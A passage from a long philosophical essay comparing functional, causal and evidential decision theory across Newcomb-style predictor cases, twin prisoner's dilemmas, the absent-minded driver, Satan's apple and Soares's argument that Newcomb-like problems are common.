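Another predictor might read the agent's deliberation correctly one time in ten and otherwise toss a coin. It is right only 55% of the time, but d is 0.1. Under FDT, taking one box is worth $550,000 and taking both is worth $451,000, so here the agent takes one. A long record of forecasts would make the gene predictor look far more impressive, and would not reveal that its forecasts don't depend on the agent's deliberation.

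MacAskill argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that most ways of predicting people are like the gene. The predictor might know that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. It might know how the agent has acted before, or it might have painted the transparent box green because green is her favourite colour and she will find it hard to leave behind. None of these methods runs anything like her algorithm, so he concludes that FDT recommends taking both boxes in "the vast majority of Newcomb cases". He finds this embarrassing for a theory that people adopted largely because it recommends taking one.

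Demski, commenting on a draft of the critique, was willing to accept that result. He separated evidential Newcomb problems, where the act is evidence about the money, from functional ones, where the money depends on the decision function. Since the transparent-box problem is functional without being evidential, he thought it would be unsurprising if some problems were evidential without being functional. He doubted that an FDT agent should want to take one box in those. MacAskill answered that the appeal of one-boxing never seemed to depend on whether the predictor was running a simulation.

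Under the gene predictor, one-boxers leave with an average of $799,000 more than two-boxers, and FDT recommends two-boxing. Neal has a point when he remarks that if "why aren't you rich?" has any force against CDT, it has the same force against FDT in a case like this. FDT's supporters can reply that every carrier finds $1,000,000 in box B, and carriers who also take box A end up $1,000 ahead of carriers who leave it. The one-boxers are richer because most of them are carriers. But causal theorists have always made this reply about Newcomb's problem in general. If FDT's supporters use it here, they can't also treat average winnings as proof that one-boxing is right elsewhere. They have to show in each case that the winnings came from how people decide.

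### Neal's category predictor

Neal gives the most detailed account of a predictor that doesn't model anyone's reasoning. The predictor sorts people by ordinary observations, such as whether they were born in North America, have taken a philosophy course, are under 180 cm tall, or have a brain volume above 1,300 cm³. Four such yes-or-no traits make 16 categories. For each category, the predictor needs w, the category's share of the population, and q, the proportion of its members who would take one box. It then picks p, the probability that it will predict "one box" for a member of that category.

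Always forecasting the commoner choice in each category seems the obvious method, but it is usually better at recognising one kind of person than the other. In one of Neal's examples, 80% of people belong to a category where only 5% take one box, and 20% belong to a category where 55% do. Forecasting the commoner choice gets 73% of one-boxers right and 89% of two-boxers. To be equally accurate about both, the predictor has to randomise so that

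R = Σ p q w / Σ q w = Σ (1 − p)(1 − q) w / Σ (1 − q) w,

with each sum running over all the categories. Here it should forecast "one box" for everybody in the small category and for a random 14% of the large one, which makes it right about 77% of the people in each group. Other invented proportions give a best accuracy of 71%, or of 94% when all the one-boxers belong to a single small category.

Nobody has built this predictor, and the hard part would be finding q. People may not do what they say they would do with an imaginary million, so the predictor has to watch recruits who believe the game is real. At first it has no record of success to show them. Neal suggests faking one, perhaps by bribing people to say that they have played before and that the forecast was right. If the recruits' choices don't support the advertised accuracy, the predictor tries again with new recruits and a lower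 figure, until the figure matches the accuracy it can reach. It can then tell participants the truth. With 20 traits there would be more than a million categories, too many to count people in each one, but a statistical model in which traits interact only in pairs would need 231 quantities.

Neal calls the difficulties ordinary ones that someone with "ample funds and flexible ethical principles" could overcome, though he expects that nobody will go to the trouble. He thinks it is feasible because groups of people differ on average in nearly everything, from liking popcorn to skill at backgammon, and it would be a strange coincidence if they did not differ in this. He allows that the search might yield an accuracy of only 50%, since that is an empirical matter, but sees little reason to expect it.

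The nearest thing to data is an experiment that the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky reported in 1992. Forty people answered several dozen questions, many of them about prisoner's dilemmas. The experimenters then offered them a Newcomb problem with about a dollar at stake and said that a program from MIT had predicted their choice from their earlier answers. Sixty-five percent took one box. The program did not exist, but Shafir and Tversky later found that a simple rule applied to the earlier answers would have correctly predicted the choices of 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. As Neal notes, these figures are probably too high, because the experimenters chose the rule using data from the same 40 people.

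### What the participants may know

EDT and CDT disagree only if a participant keeps the same confidence R in the forecast whichever choice she considers, and she can't do this if she knows too much. In a story by Christopher Viger and colleagues, an oracle called Cassandra, who is right 99% of the time, asks a student only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. The student is one, and she knows that nearly all her classmates take both boxes. She can therefore work out before choosing that box B is empty, so under EDT too, she should take both.

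The condition holds exactly if participants don't know their own category, which is plausible when the categories depend on brain volume or gene variants. It can also hold if they know their category but have no idea how its members choose. Neal calculated how much such a participant should trust the forecast when R is 0.7 and there are two categories. Her confidence should be exactly 0.7 if the categories are equal in size, about 0.72 if hers holds 80% of the population, and about 0.63 if hers holds the other 20%.

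A participant's private knowledge is a bigger threat to her confidence in the prediction. In one of Neal's examples, that confidence falls to 0.56 if she has a trait that the predictor ignores and that only a fifth of people share. If she thinks of an argument for taking both boxes that seems clever and unusual to her, she may doubt that a predictor who knows only her category could have anticipated it. Neal leaves open whether a real experiment would satisfy every condition. He claims only that it is easy to imagine one that did, with no fantastic elements, and that this is enough to make what to do in it a serious question.

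His own answer, which he reaches through simpler cases, is to take both boxes. In the ordinary smoking lesion case, the lesion affects people's desires, and he believes everyone agrees that they should smoke. He then supposes that the lesion instead affects how they decide, so they feel no urge that would reveal it, and he still thinks they should smoke. Next he describes an impersonal Newcomb problem, in which the predictor makes one forecast for a whole population and fills everyone's opaque box if it predicts that most people will take only that box. Either everyone gets the million or no one does, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers. An EDT agent still takes one box, because her own choice suggests what most people chose.

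The category predictor adds only a more complicated set of shared causes. Neal imagines a town of Norwegians and Italians who differ in religion, diet, reading and family ties. A predictor there is right 80% of the time, and the participant can't tell whether it relies on church lists, library records or bowling scores. Neal argues that if she knew which causes linked her choice to the forecast, she would take both boxes whatever they were, so she should take both without knowing. Ahmed rejects this kind of argument because her act is evidence about the money before she learns the cause, but not afterwards. He regards these as two different problems that may have different answers.

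An FDT agent doesn't need to settle that dispute if d really is zero. She takes both boxes whether or not she knows her category, because learning it would not make the forecast depend on her.

### When the data include people who decide alike

Predicting from a social category does not guarantee that d is zero. The category predictor learned its proportions from the choices of other people, who also had decision functions. Neal considers the idea that an FDT agent who supposes that her own function returned "one box" should also suppose that some of those people chose differently than they did. He calls this "a rather extravagant hypothetical" and does not pursue it.

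Demski found it quite plausible. In his example, a Scot takes two boxes because of a fairy tale that 10% of Scots read as children. If she supposes that she takes one box instead, perhaps she should suppose that the other readers do too. He added that the forecast might not change even if that 10% of Scots chose differently.

The agent's decision might not change the prediction, but with the usual prizes it doesn't need to be likely to. Suppose the predictor forecasts for every Scot whatever most Scots do, and 10% of Scots decide as the agent does. She has no idea what the other 90% choose, so every proportion seems equally likely to her. Her 10% decides the majority if the one-boxers among the others make up between 40% and 50% of all Scots. The chance of that is 10 in 90, so d is about 0.11, more than a hundred times the threshold for one-boxing. Even if only one Scot in 900 decided as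 she does, d would be just above the threshold.

This holds only if the agent does not know how Scots choose. In the gene example, she knew that nine in ten carriers take one box. People who decide as she does would have to make up more than 40% of carriers to change the majority, so d stays at zero for any believable number of them. MacAskill's claim that FDT treats all such predictors as mere statistics is therefore too general. FDT's advice depends on what the agent knows about the group and on how many of its members she counts as running her function, and FDT's supporters have no agreed way of counting them.

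### Prediction by simulating the chooser

Neal does not think a predictor could reach an accuracy such as 99.99% by sorting people into categories. Some people's choices depend on whether a particular memory comes to mind as they think, or on whether their pencil breaks in the middle of a calculation. To predict nearly all of these choices correctly, a predictor would have to measure each person's brain in detail and simulate her thoughts and surroundings.

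He then argues that CDT itself recommends one box. He assumes functionalism, the view that having a mind is a matter of how a system's states work together and not of what it is made of. A sufficiently detailed simulation of the agent would then be conscious, and it would have the same experience of sitting in front of two boxes. The agent can't tell whether she is the flesh-and-blood participant or the simulation. If she is the participant, leaving box A costs her $1,000. If she is the simulation, choosing one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real box B. With an even chance of each, one-boxing gains

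½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500

by purely causal reasoning, and the figure is the same for any accuracy. With these prizes, CDT recommends one box as long as the chance of being the simulation is above 1 in 1,001, so the agent doesn't have to be confident that functionalism is true.

If this is right, FDT adds little. CDT agents would already take one box in the cases where one-boxing seems most attractive, and Neal thinks they are right to take both boxes in all other cases.

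The argument works only if the simulation cares what happens to the participant. A simulation that will end as soon as it has chosen gains nothing from the money, so a purely selfish agent would ignore the possibility that she is the simulation and take both boxes. Neal concedes this but thinks such selfishness is bizarre and perhaps incoherent. He says that people change from minute to minute, and that someone who cared only about her present self would have no reason to provide for her future self either. In the discussion of Bomb, one reader of *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* granted that a selfish person would want to bind herself in advance to help her copies, but doubted that she would have any reason to help them if she was already in the situation and had not bound herself.

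If the simulation isn't conscious, as Bentham's Bulldog stipulated for Bomb, the agent knows that she is the real participant. Neal says he would then treat the forecast like one based on categories and take both boxes. An FDT agent would still take one box, because an unconscious simulation computes her decision function just as well as a conscious one. FDT is therefore redundant only if, for every simulation good enough to track the agent, she could be the one being simulated. Neal admits that he can't say whether a simulation could be too faithful to count as statistics but too crude to be conscious.

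Very accurate prediction may not require simulation either. A reader of MacAskill's critique raised this possibility, along with the reply that any sufficiently accurate model of a conscious person would itself be conscious. That reply seems wrong about easy cases. Someone who has defended two-boxing in print for thirty years is very predictable, and a predictor can look at a list of her publications without creating a second conscious mind. Neal could answer that his predictor must be equally good with undecided people, and he may be right about them. But FDT and CDT can still disagree about the easy cases, because if the two-boxer's decision function had returned "one box", she would presumably have published something else.

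Neal's argument gives no reason to think highly accurate predictors are more feasible. He calls them far-fetched with current technology and says quantum physics rules out a perfect copy of a person even in principle. Nobody knows whether an imperfect copy would make the same choices as the original.

### MacAskill's sudden switch

MacAskill also objects that FDT's recommendation changes abruptly as a predictor becomes more sophisticated. He imagines a physical process, like the smoking lesion, that inclines people towards one box and also causes money to appear in box B. FDT recommends taking both boxes. He then changes the case so that the process no longer produces the money itself. Instead, another agent examines the process, sees which way it will incline the participant, and fills box B accordingly. MacAskill expects FDT's supporters to say that she should now take one box, because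 the agent is making a prediction, and he thinks it arbitrary that the agent's presence should matter so much. He also considers intermediate cases, in which the agent understands only part of what it is doing, or nothing at all, or in which the process itself gradually grows more complicated until it resembles a predictor. He argues that at some point in such a series, a tiny physical change must switch FDT's recommendation from both boxes to one.

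The formula for d gives different answers in these two stories. Adding a go-between who only reads the process doesn't change d. The process would have been the same whatever the participant's function returned, so an FDT agent takes both boxes with or without the go-between. MacAskill attributes to FDT's supporters a view they don't need to hold.

In the other story, the process gradually becomes a model of how the participant deliberates. As it does, d rises from zero and the advantage of taking one box increases.

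| Tracking share d | Expected gain from taking one box instead of both |
|---|---|
| 0 | −$1,000 |
| 0.0009 | −$100 |
| 0.001 | $0 |
| 0.0011 | $100 |
| 0.01 | $9,000 |
| 0.5 | $499,000 |

The advice does change at a single point, but the two options are worth the same there, so an agent who misjudges d slightly loses very little. Demski made a similar reply. Under every theory that maximises expected value, the advice switches when an option goes from being worth slightly less than another to slightly more. CDT's advice can switch this way when, for instance, an agent is unsure which of two causal structures she is in and her probabilities shift a little.

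This works only if d can take values between zero and one as the process changes. It can if the predictor sometimes consults a good model and sometimes a list of nationalities. It also can, in effect, if the agent is unsure whether the model follows her reasoning, because she can use her expected value for d. But if a process either runs her algorithm or doesn't, and a small change can switch it between the two, then d jumps and MacAskill's objection stands. The formula reduces his objection to the unsolved question of when two systems compute the same function.

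### Pragmatic FDT

The defender of FDT who compared Bomb to ransomware in July 2026 tried to get around that question. Under what the defender calls pragmatic FDT, an agent never asks whether two algorithms are the same in the abstract. She decides in four steps:

1. She works out what CDT recommends and how much it is worth. This is her default.
2. She searches for parts of the world whose inputs and outputs match those of her own decision process once she has relabelled them.
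3. For each match, she finds the policy that would be best if the other process followed suit, and weights the result by the probability that the match is real. With the remaining probability, the world takes no notice of her policy.
4. She adopts the best of these policies if it beats the default. Otherwise she does what CDT recommends.

The search for matching processes relies on ordinary tests, such as trying many inputs on a process or running randomised trials on a supposed predictor. An exact copy of the agent is the easiest match to establish, but less similar processes can also match. Two programs with different code may always make the same chess move, and two negotiators from the same culture may respond alike to a low offer while having little else in common.

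If the agent uses the same probability to evaluate both of her options, the third step yields the formula for d, with the probability of a match replacing the tracking share. The advice then changes gradually with the evidence. It also depends on who is choosing, because one agent may find a match that another cannot, and the second agent will then follow CDT. The defender accepts this, and also accepts that the method would fail against a predictor who rewarded people for choosing their second-best policy.

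The procedure's recommendation changes more than once as predictors become more skilled, and the defender thinks it should. If the predictor goes by nationality, the agent can't find a match, because no policy of hers would change where she was born, so she takes both boxes. A Scot who takes only one box is overestimating the predictor. If the predictor runs a simulation of the agent, the match is obvious and she takes one box. But if she can tell when she is inside the simulation, her best policy is to take one box there and both in reality, which earns her $1,001,000. Neal makes the same point and adds that such a predictor would not stay accurate for long.

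The defender also considers a case between nationality and simulation, in which the predictor is a perceptive person with a good instinct for what people will do. The agent would like him to see that she will take one box if he is sharp enough to tell, and both if he isn't. She can't easily convey this to someone who doesn't know her well, so the defender concludes that she should usually take both boxes and that the predictor will usually foresee it.

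With the standard prizes, this verdict doesn't seem to follow from the procedure. If the agent thinks there is even a 1% chance that the judge's forecast follows her decision, taking one box gains her an expected $10,000 at a cost of $1,000. The defender's conclusion is more reasonable when the prizes are closer together. If the large prize is ten times the small one, taking one box is better only if that chance is more than 10%.

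### A shrewd human judge

The human judge is the predictor that people are most likely to meet, and the one for which d is hardest to estimate. Suppose a judge interviews the agent and is right about 80% of people, whichever choice they make. If he reads some people perfectly and guesses at random about the rest, d is 0.6. But he probably does neither. He notices her job and her accent, which would have been the same whatever her decision function returned in Newcomb's problem. He also notices how she talks about keeping promises and what she did the last time somebody trusted her with money, which might have been different.

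Whether this second kind of clue tracks her decision depends on what else she supposes would be different if her function returned another output. If she supposes that only its output for this one problem changes, her remarks about promises and her past conduct stay the same, the judge makes the same forecast, and d is close to zero. If she supposes that she is a different kind of decision-maker, who would have talked and behaved differently for years, the judge would often have made a different forecast, and d could be as high as 0.6. The same ambiguity applies to the rule that Shafir and Tversky found, which predicted people's choices from their answers to other problems, and to MacAskill's predictor who knows how the agent has acted before.

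An FDT agent could treat this as another uncertainty. With the usual prizes, a 1% credence in the more generous reading is enough, because 1% of 0.6 is six times the threshold. If the large prize were only ten times the small one, the agent would need about 17%. But assigning credences makes sense only if one of the readings is correct, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't say which supposition the agent ought to make.

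An experiment could measure how closely the judge's forecasts track people's decisions. Researchers might give a random half of the participants a persuasive lecture in favour of one-boxing before the interview. Suppose the lecture raised the share who took one box by 40 percentage points, and the share whom the judge expected to do so by 20. Then d, the tracking share, would be about one half for decisions changed by the lecture, provided that the lecture affected his forecasts only by changing those decisions. The same judge might have a different d for someone with a habit built up over twenty years, because it might show more clearly in her face.

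## Cases for choosing a policy in which nobody predicts

In some decision problems nobody predicts anything, yet a CDT agent seems to do worse than she could have. If the right response to these problems is to choose a policy, or the output of a decision function, then the case for FDT does not depend entirely on predictors.

### The prisoner's dilemma with a twin

Yudkowsky and Soares open their paper with a problem of this kind. An agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms, and each chooses to cooperate or defect. Each receives $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, she receives $1,001,000 and the other receives nothing. Both know they reason the same way, and neither can affect what the other does.

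A CDT agent defects, because defecting gets her $1,000 more whatever her twin does. Her twin reasons identically, so each gets $1,000. An FDT agent asks what the reasoning she shares with her twin should conclude. If it concludes "cooperate", each gets $1,000,000, so she cooperates. An EDT agent also cooperates, because her cooperation would be excellent evidence that her twin cooperates too.

Lewis treated the prisoner's dilemma as another form of Newcomb's problem. He argued that nobody has to make a forecast, as long as the $1,000,000 depends on some process that would allow one. The process can run before, during or after the choice. One such process is to put a replica of the agent in the same situation and see what she does. In the prisoner's dilemma, the other prisoner can serve as the replica.

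If Lewis is right, a Newcomb-like problem requires only a second person who decides in a similar way. But exact psychological twins are about as hard to find as near-perfect predictors, so a critic can make the same complaint about twins. The complaint is weaker for software, which anyone can copy exactly.

The strongest version of the case uses a deterministic AI system that wants money only for itself. Somebody makes a perfect copy, moves it too far away for any signal to arrive in time, and gives both systems identical inputs, so they behave identically. Each can cooperate by sending the other $1,000,000 or defect by taking $1,000. Suppose the system follows CDT and is 99% sure that its copy will defect. It values cooperating at $10,000 and defecting at $11,000, so it defects. But the $10,000 averages two outcomes, and the one it considers more likely, in which it cooperates while its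 copy defects, cannot happen unless a machine breaks down.

For FDT to recommend that human prisoners cooperate, only the part of each mind that makes this choice has to compute the same function. Two people may work through a simple game by the same steps even if they would draw quite different pictures when asked. With these payoffs, the chance that they compute the same function for this choice has to exceed only one in a thousand, as in Newcomb's problem.

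### Ten voters and a gym habit

Yudkowsky and Soares end with two examples closer to ordinary life. In one, ten people each decide separately whether to pay $1,000 for access to a voting booth, and each receives $1,000,000 only if all ten vote. They say that if everyone knows the whole group follows CDT, nobody will vote unless they are already convinced that the others will. FDT agents vote, because each recognises that the others reason the same way she does.

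This example is weaker than the twin's dilemma, since CDT doesn't rule out voting. A CDT agent who expected the other nine to vote would vote too, for a gain of $999,000. She needs only a 0.1% chance that all nine will vote, which is about a 46% chance for each if they decide independently. The difficulty is that if CDT agents all start out expecting nobody to vote, CDT gives them no reason to expect anything else.

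An FDT agent has a reason to expect otherwise. Even if everyone who reasons differently from her stays at home, voting is worthwhile when there is more than a 0.1% chance that all nine reason as she does. If each person reasons as she does independently of the others, this again requires each to be about 46% likely to do so.

In the other example, someone values getting fit at $1,000,000 and skipping a gym session at $1,000, and getting fit takes a few dozen sessions. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, a CDT agent always skips, because going today is neither necessary nor sufficient for her future selves to go. An FDT agent sees that next week's decision will be just like this week's, so she treats herself as making all of these decisions at once, and she goes.

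Whether a CDT agent skips depends on details missing from the story. Suppose fitness takes exactly 36 sessions and she has 36 weeks. If she has attended 35, she will attend the last one, which costs her $1,000 and brings $1,000,000. Foreseeing this, she will also attend the 35th, and by the same reasoning every session back to the first. She fails only in other versions of the story. With no deadline, starting next week always looks $1,000 better than starting today, so she may never start. Or she may expect her later self to care more about that evening's comfort than she does now.

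The FDT agent's argument requires her decisions on different days to be alike, and they never are entirely, because next week she will remember whether she went this week. Going once may also make it easier to go again, but that is an ordinary causal effect, which a CDT agent would count too. With 36 sessions at stake, she needs only about a one in a thousand chance that today's decision determines the others. Still, someone who has joined and abandoned five gyms has good evidence that one day's resolve doesn't last until the next.

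### Neal's case for defecting and staying at home

Neal thinks CDT gives the right answer both in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma and in large elections. In his version of the dilemma, two embezzlers, Alice and Sue, have each arranged for their employer to pay the other $1,000,000. At the last minute, each discovers that she can change her order to pay herself $1,000 instead. They care only about money, will never meet again, and know little about how the other thinks.

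An EDT agent in Alice's position would treat her choice as a small sample of how embezzlers behave. Neal calculates that this is enough to make her cooperate unless she already knows as much as she would from watching about 1,000 embezzlers, half of whom cooperated and half of whom defected. Ahmed answers the tickle defence here by saying that Alice and her partner may deliberate in the same way, and that she can't know where that deliberation leads until she has decided. According to Schwarz, Ahmed accepts only versions of the prisoner's dilemma as realistic Newcomb problems.

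Neal replies that nobody has predicted Alice in particular, since Sue's choice is just as good a guide to what any other embezzler would do. He compares this to his impersonal Newcomb problem, in which a single forecast covers everyone. If embezzlers from one population met in random pairs, the cooperators would end up $1,000 poorer on average than the defectors. Cooperators could end up richer if people met only members of their own group and some groups were more cooperative than others, but nobody chooses her group. Neal suspects that people who still feel uneasy about defecting are reacting morally to the assumption that Alice and Sue care about nobody else.

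Neal is right about the averages, but he compares different people in one population, while an FDT agent would compare two ways the population could have been. Suppose 10% of embezzlers decide exactly as Alice does. If their shared function returns "cooperate" instead of "defect", everyone's chance of meeting a cooperator rises by ten percentage points. Alice and those like her each gain $100,000 from this and give up $1,000. They still finish $1,000 behind the defectors, who benefit from the same change, but $99,000 ahead of where they would have been. If Alice and Sue are connected only by something like their education, FDT recommends defecting, as Neal does.

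Neal imagines a referendum that passes only if more than half of all eligible voters vote yes. A selfish supporter who follows CDT stays at home, because her vote almost certainly won't decide the result. An EDT agent votes, because her voting is evidence that people like her will vote too. Real voters may not reason this way, and Neal cites a simpler explanation of turnout from Aaron Edlin, Andrew Gelman and Noah Kaplan. As an electorate grows, the chance that one vote decides the result shrinks, but the number of people who benefit grows in proportion. Someone who cares about those people can therefore have a good causal reason to vote.

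Neal also describes an election in which following EDT leads to a strange choice. Tolerant people lean liberal and conscientious people lean conservative. One voter is both tolerant and conscientious, and she supports the liberal candidate. She believes that her decision whether to vote indicates what other conscientious people will do, and most of them are conservatives. According to EDT, she should stay at home even if voting is no trouble for her, because her voting would be evidence that more conservatives will vote.

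An FDT agent can avoid this conclusion. A conservative with the same decision function supports the other candidate, so her input to the function would be different and the output could be too. The liberal can therefore suppose that the function returns "vote" for people in her position while conservatives do whatever they were going to do. But this assumes that she can change the output for one input without changing it for a similar one, which Schwarz questioned in 2018.

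### The absent-minded driver

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a problem involving only one person. A man in a bar is planning his drive home. The motorway has two exits that look the same, and when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed the other. The first exit leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0) and the second leads home (payoff 4). If he passes both, he spends the night in a motel (payoff 1).

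He can't plan to take only the second exit, because he won't know which one it is. Always exiting yields 0 and always continuing yields 1. He can do better by leaving it to chance. If he continues with probability p at each exit, his expected payoff is

p² × 1 + p(1 − p) × 4 = 4p − 3p².

This is highest when p is 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

He then drives off and comes to an exit. With this plan he reaches the first exit on every trip and the second on two trips in three, so Piccione and Rubinstein give him a probability of 0.6 that he is at the first. If he can now choose a new p for the rest of the journey, he expects

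0.6 × (4p − 3p²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3p),

which is highest when p is 1/3. By this calculation the new plan is worth 1.8 and the old one 1.6. He has received no new information, since he knew he would reach an exit, and his goals are the same. But a driver who followed the new plan at both exits would average only 1.

The puzzle also arises for a driver who can't randomise. The best plan he can make in the bar is to continue at every exit. When he reaches an exit, he thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second, so exiting seems worth 2. But if he would exit at any exit he reached, he must be at the first one, where exiting is a disaster.

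In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein discuss the replies they received. Several economists answered that the driver controls only what he does at the exit in front of him. Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, concluded that there is no inconsistency. If the driver takes it as given that he continues with probability 2/3 at the other exit, exiting now is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, and continuing is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. He therefore has no reason to abandon his plan. *The Forgetful Passenger* repeats that the best decision at the planning stage is also the best one on the road, and *Remarks on the absentminded driver* likewise argues that he only appears to be in danger of going back on his plan.

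Itzhak Gilboa reached the same plan by treating the driver as two agents, each equally likely to be the one at the first exit. Piccione and Rubinstein object that Gilboa's game has a second solution, in which one agent always exits and the other always continues. Its average payoff is 2, which no single driver can achieve. Joseph Halpern kept the original plan by assuming that the driver reconsiders only at the first exit. Piccione and Rubinstein find this hard to justify, because a driver who reconsiders and decides to keep his plan could just as well be at the second exit.

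Barton Lipman described the opposite assumption, that the driver's decision now will also apply at any later exit. The only stable plan is then to exit with probability 5/9, which gives an expected payoff of about 1.19. Piccione and Rubinstein don't endorse this plan, but they ask why a driver should think that his choice now is no evidence about what he will do in identical circumstances later. They say they are "still confused" about how to resolve the paradox.

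An FDT agent starts from the point they raise. Her decision function receives the same input at both exits, so it returns the same probability at both. She picks 2/3, the best probability for the whole trip, using the same calculation she would have made in the bar. *Absentminded driver*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum, notes that there is no outside Omega here and that the correlation comes entirely from the driver's imperfect memory. It treats the simplicity of the calculation as a point in FDT's favour. This seems fair because, in the reply from Aumann and colleagues, the driver is indifferent between exiting and continuing, so she has no positive reason to keep to 2/3.

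Still, other theories can reach 2/3. A CDT agent can get there by their route. An EDT agent who counts every exit she might be at as a separate case, and accounts for how her choice of p affects how often she reaches the second exit, will continue with a probability of about 0.53 and average 1.28. But *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) considers EDT with double halving, a rule for forming beliefs under which arriving at an exit doesn't change the driver's probabilities for how the whole trip will go. An EDT agent who follows this rule again maximises 4p − 3p² and chooses 2/3.

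Piccione and Rubinstein mention an older interpretation of the problem in which the driver is an organisation whose members can't communicate and must follow the same instructions. A firm that writes one rule for all its branches is choosing a policy in this sense, whether or not anyone is trying to predict it.

### Resolute choice and binding

Edward McClennen defended keeping to plans in his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, and his argument doesn't use predictors or decision functions. A resolute agent, as he describes her, adopts the best plan and carries it out because she adopted it, even where she would choose differently if she were starting afresh. Someone who expects to skip the gym might pay a friend to fine her if she does, but a resolute agent can save that money because she will go as planned.

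*Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) discusses a case in which following a plan would help, although nobody predicts or forgets anything. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the last, and offers them all to Eve within two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 to her, and each piece is worth its fraction of the apple. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she will be expelled from Eden, which is worth −10 to her. Accepting any one piece leaves her better off whatever she does about the rest. If she treats her choices as independent, CDT and EDT both recommend accepting every piece, and she ends up with −9. If she had taken only the first ten pieces, she would have ended up with almost 1.

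Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, who devised this case, blame Eve's inability to bind herself rather than the theory she follows. Meacham calls the general form of this defence the Binding Principle. Under this principle, a bad result doesn't count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. He rejects it, comparing it to an older excuse that blamed bad results on an agent's inability to randomise. He also points out that "binding" must mean having an extra option, such as a machine that will refuse later pieces for Eve. More willpower would not help her, because an agent who always follows CDT will never carry out a plan that violates it.

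FDT's advocates go further and say that she doesn't need the machine. Yudkowsky and Soares write that FDT agents "always act as they would have precommitted to act". This assumes that if it is rational to commit to an act, it is also rational to carry it out, which Parfit questioned with his example of the drugged man.

In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz gives the causal theorist's answer. He accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that an ideally rational agent who hears about Newcomb's problem before the forecast will bind herself to take one box. When the time comes, she will take one box without deciding to, because by then she is an automaton executing a plan. So even if it is wise to bind oneself, it doesn't follow that someone who is still free to choose should take one box.

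This is convincing when a pill or a machine binds the agent, but less so when she has only made up her mind. A resolute gym-goer remembers her plan, thinks about staying on the sofa, and goes. In the version with no deadline, a causal theorist has to say that the gym-goer either isn't really deciding or is deciding irrationally, and neither seems a natural description of her.

Wolfgang Spohn has suggested that people should bind themselves to one-boxing even before they have heard of any predictor. Schwarz answers with a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge. The agent sees the usual two boxes, but the demon has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if she found that the agent would take both boxes in Newcomb's original problem. Everyone takes both boxes here, so people committed to one-boxing in the original problem leave with $1,000 and people committed to two-boxing leave with $1,001,000.

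Yudkowsky and Soares would call this unfair, because the payoff depends on what the agent would do in a different problem. Schwarz thinks it is no more unfair or far-fetched than the original problem. One reader replied that people often trust others because of their character, whereas vengeful demons are rare. This is sensible, but it makes the case for binding oneself in advance depend on how common each kind of predictor is.

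### Which cases favour FDT

Choosing a plan helps only if the agent evaluates plans in the right way. In a case from Schwarz, the agent can go through a left-hand door to a box with $7, or through a right-hand door to a black box and a white box, of which she must take one. A psychologist has worked out which of the two she would take and put $10 in it, but she has no idea which one that is. A CDT agent therefore values "right, then black" and "right, then white" at $5 each, and so plans to go left. Yet going right is worth $10, since whichever box she takes will be the full one. An FDT agent goes right, because she expects the money to be in the box of whichever colour her function returns.

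In the problems without a predictor, the theories compare as follows.

| Problem | CDT | EDT | Resolute choice | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twin prisoner's dilemma | defect | cooperate | depends on an earlier plan | cooperate |
| Ten voters | vote if the others seem likely enough to | vote | depends on an earlier plan | vote |
| Gym with no deadline | put it off | go, if today is a sign of later weeks | go | go |
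| Absent-minded driver | continue with probability 2/3 | 2/3 or about 0.53 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Satan's apple | take every piece | take every piece | stop in time | stop in time, if choosing a policy |

The apple is the clearest case for choosing a whole policy, and the two versions of FDT lead to different choices in it. Each piece is a different input, so an agent who picks her function's output for one input at a time will accept every piece, just as a CDT agent does. Yudkowsky and Soares believed that the difference between acts and policies mattered only in problems with several agents, but the apple seems to be an exception. However, a resolute agent also avoids expulsion, and she doesn't need an account of subjunctive dependence.

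The twin's dilemma favours FDT over CDT and over resolute choice, which offers no guidance to prisoners who never made a plan. It gives no reason to choose policies rather than acts, since the prisoners observe nothing before choosing, and no reason to prefer FDT to EDT. The case of the conscientious voter does favour FDT over EDT. Together, the two cases support the best argument for FDT without predictors, which is that an agent should cooperate with someone who shares her reasoning and ignore people who merely share her temperament. That argument depends on FDT's unfinished account of the difference between shared reasoning and shared temperament. To defend the advice that most sets FDT apart, such as leaving a visible $1,000 in box A without having planned to, its supporters still need somebody who predicts what the agent would do.

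## Whether people already face predictors of this kind

The driver in Parfit's hitchhiker is good at spotting liars but has no other special powers. If ordinary people read each other well enough, then friends, employers and business partners are predictors too, and a critic is wrong to say that nobody has met one. Soares made a similar argument in *Newcomblike problems are the norm* (2014), an essay published three years before the main paper on FDT.

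### Soares's argument from leaked information

Soares grants that perfect mind-readers don't exist, but thinks stories about them make a common kind of problem easier to see. People constantly reveal how they make decisions through involuntary facial expressions, habits and reputations. Others pick this up at first sight, often without trying, and few people choose an employee or a flatmate without first getting to know the candidates. Soares says that whenever somebody acts on such information, the person who revealed it is in a Newcomb-like problem. When he worked at Google and needed half a dozen team leads to approve a project, he tailored his pitch to what he expected would persuade each of them. He says this put the team leads in Newcomb-like problems.

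The leaked information doesn't have to be very accurate, as long as it correlates with what the person eventually does and would have been different if she had been going to act differently. Soares puts the second condition in brackets, but FDT depends on it. Without it, the definition would also cover the smoking lesion problem.

Even with the condition, the definition covers many situations where CDT and FDT give the same advice. A team lead who hears a well-chosen pitch should approve the project if it is good, whichever theory she follows. Soares concedes that leaks often make too little difference to the payoffs to matter, and that people usually cope with the rest because they care about honour, fairness and their reputation. So his claim that most human decisions are Newcomb-like depends partly on how he defines the term. It would be more useful to know how often a leak changes what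 someone ought to do.

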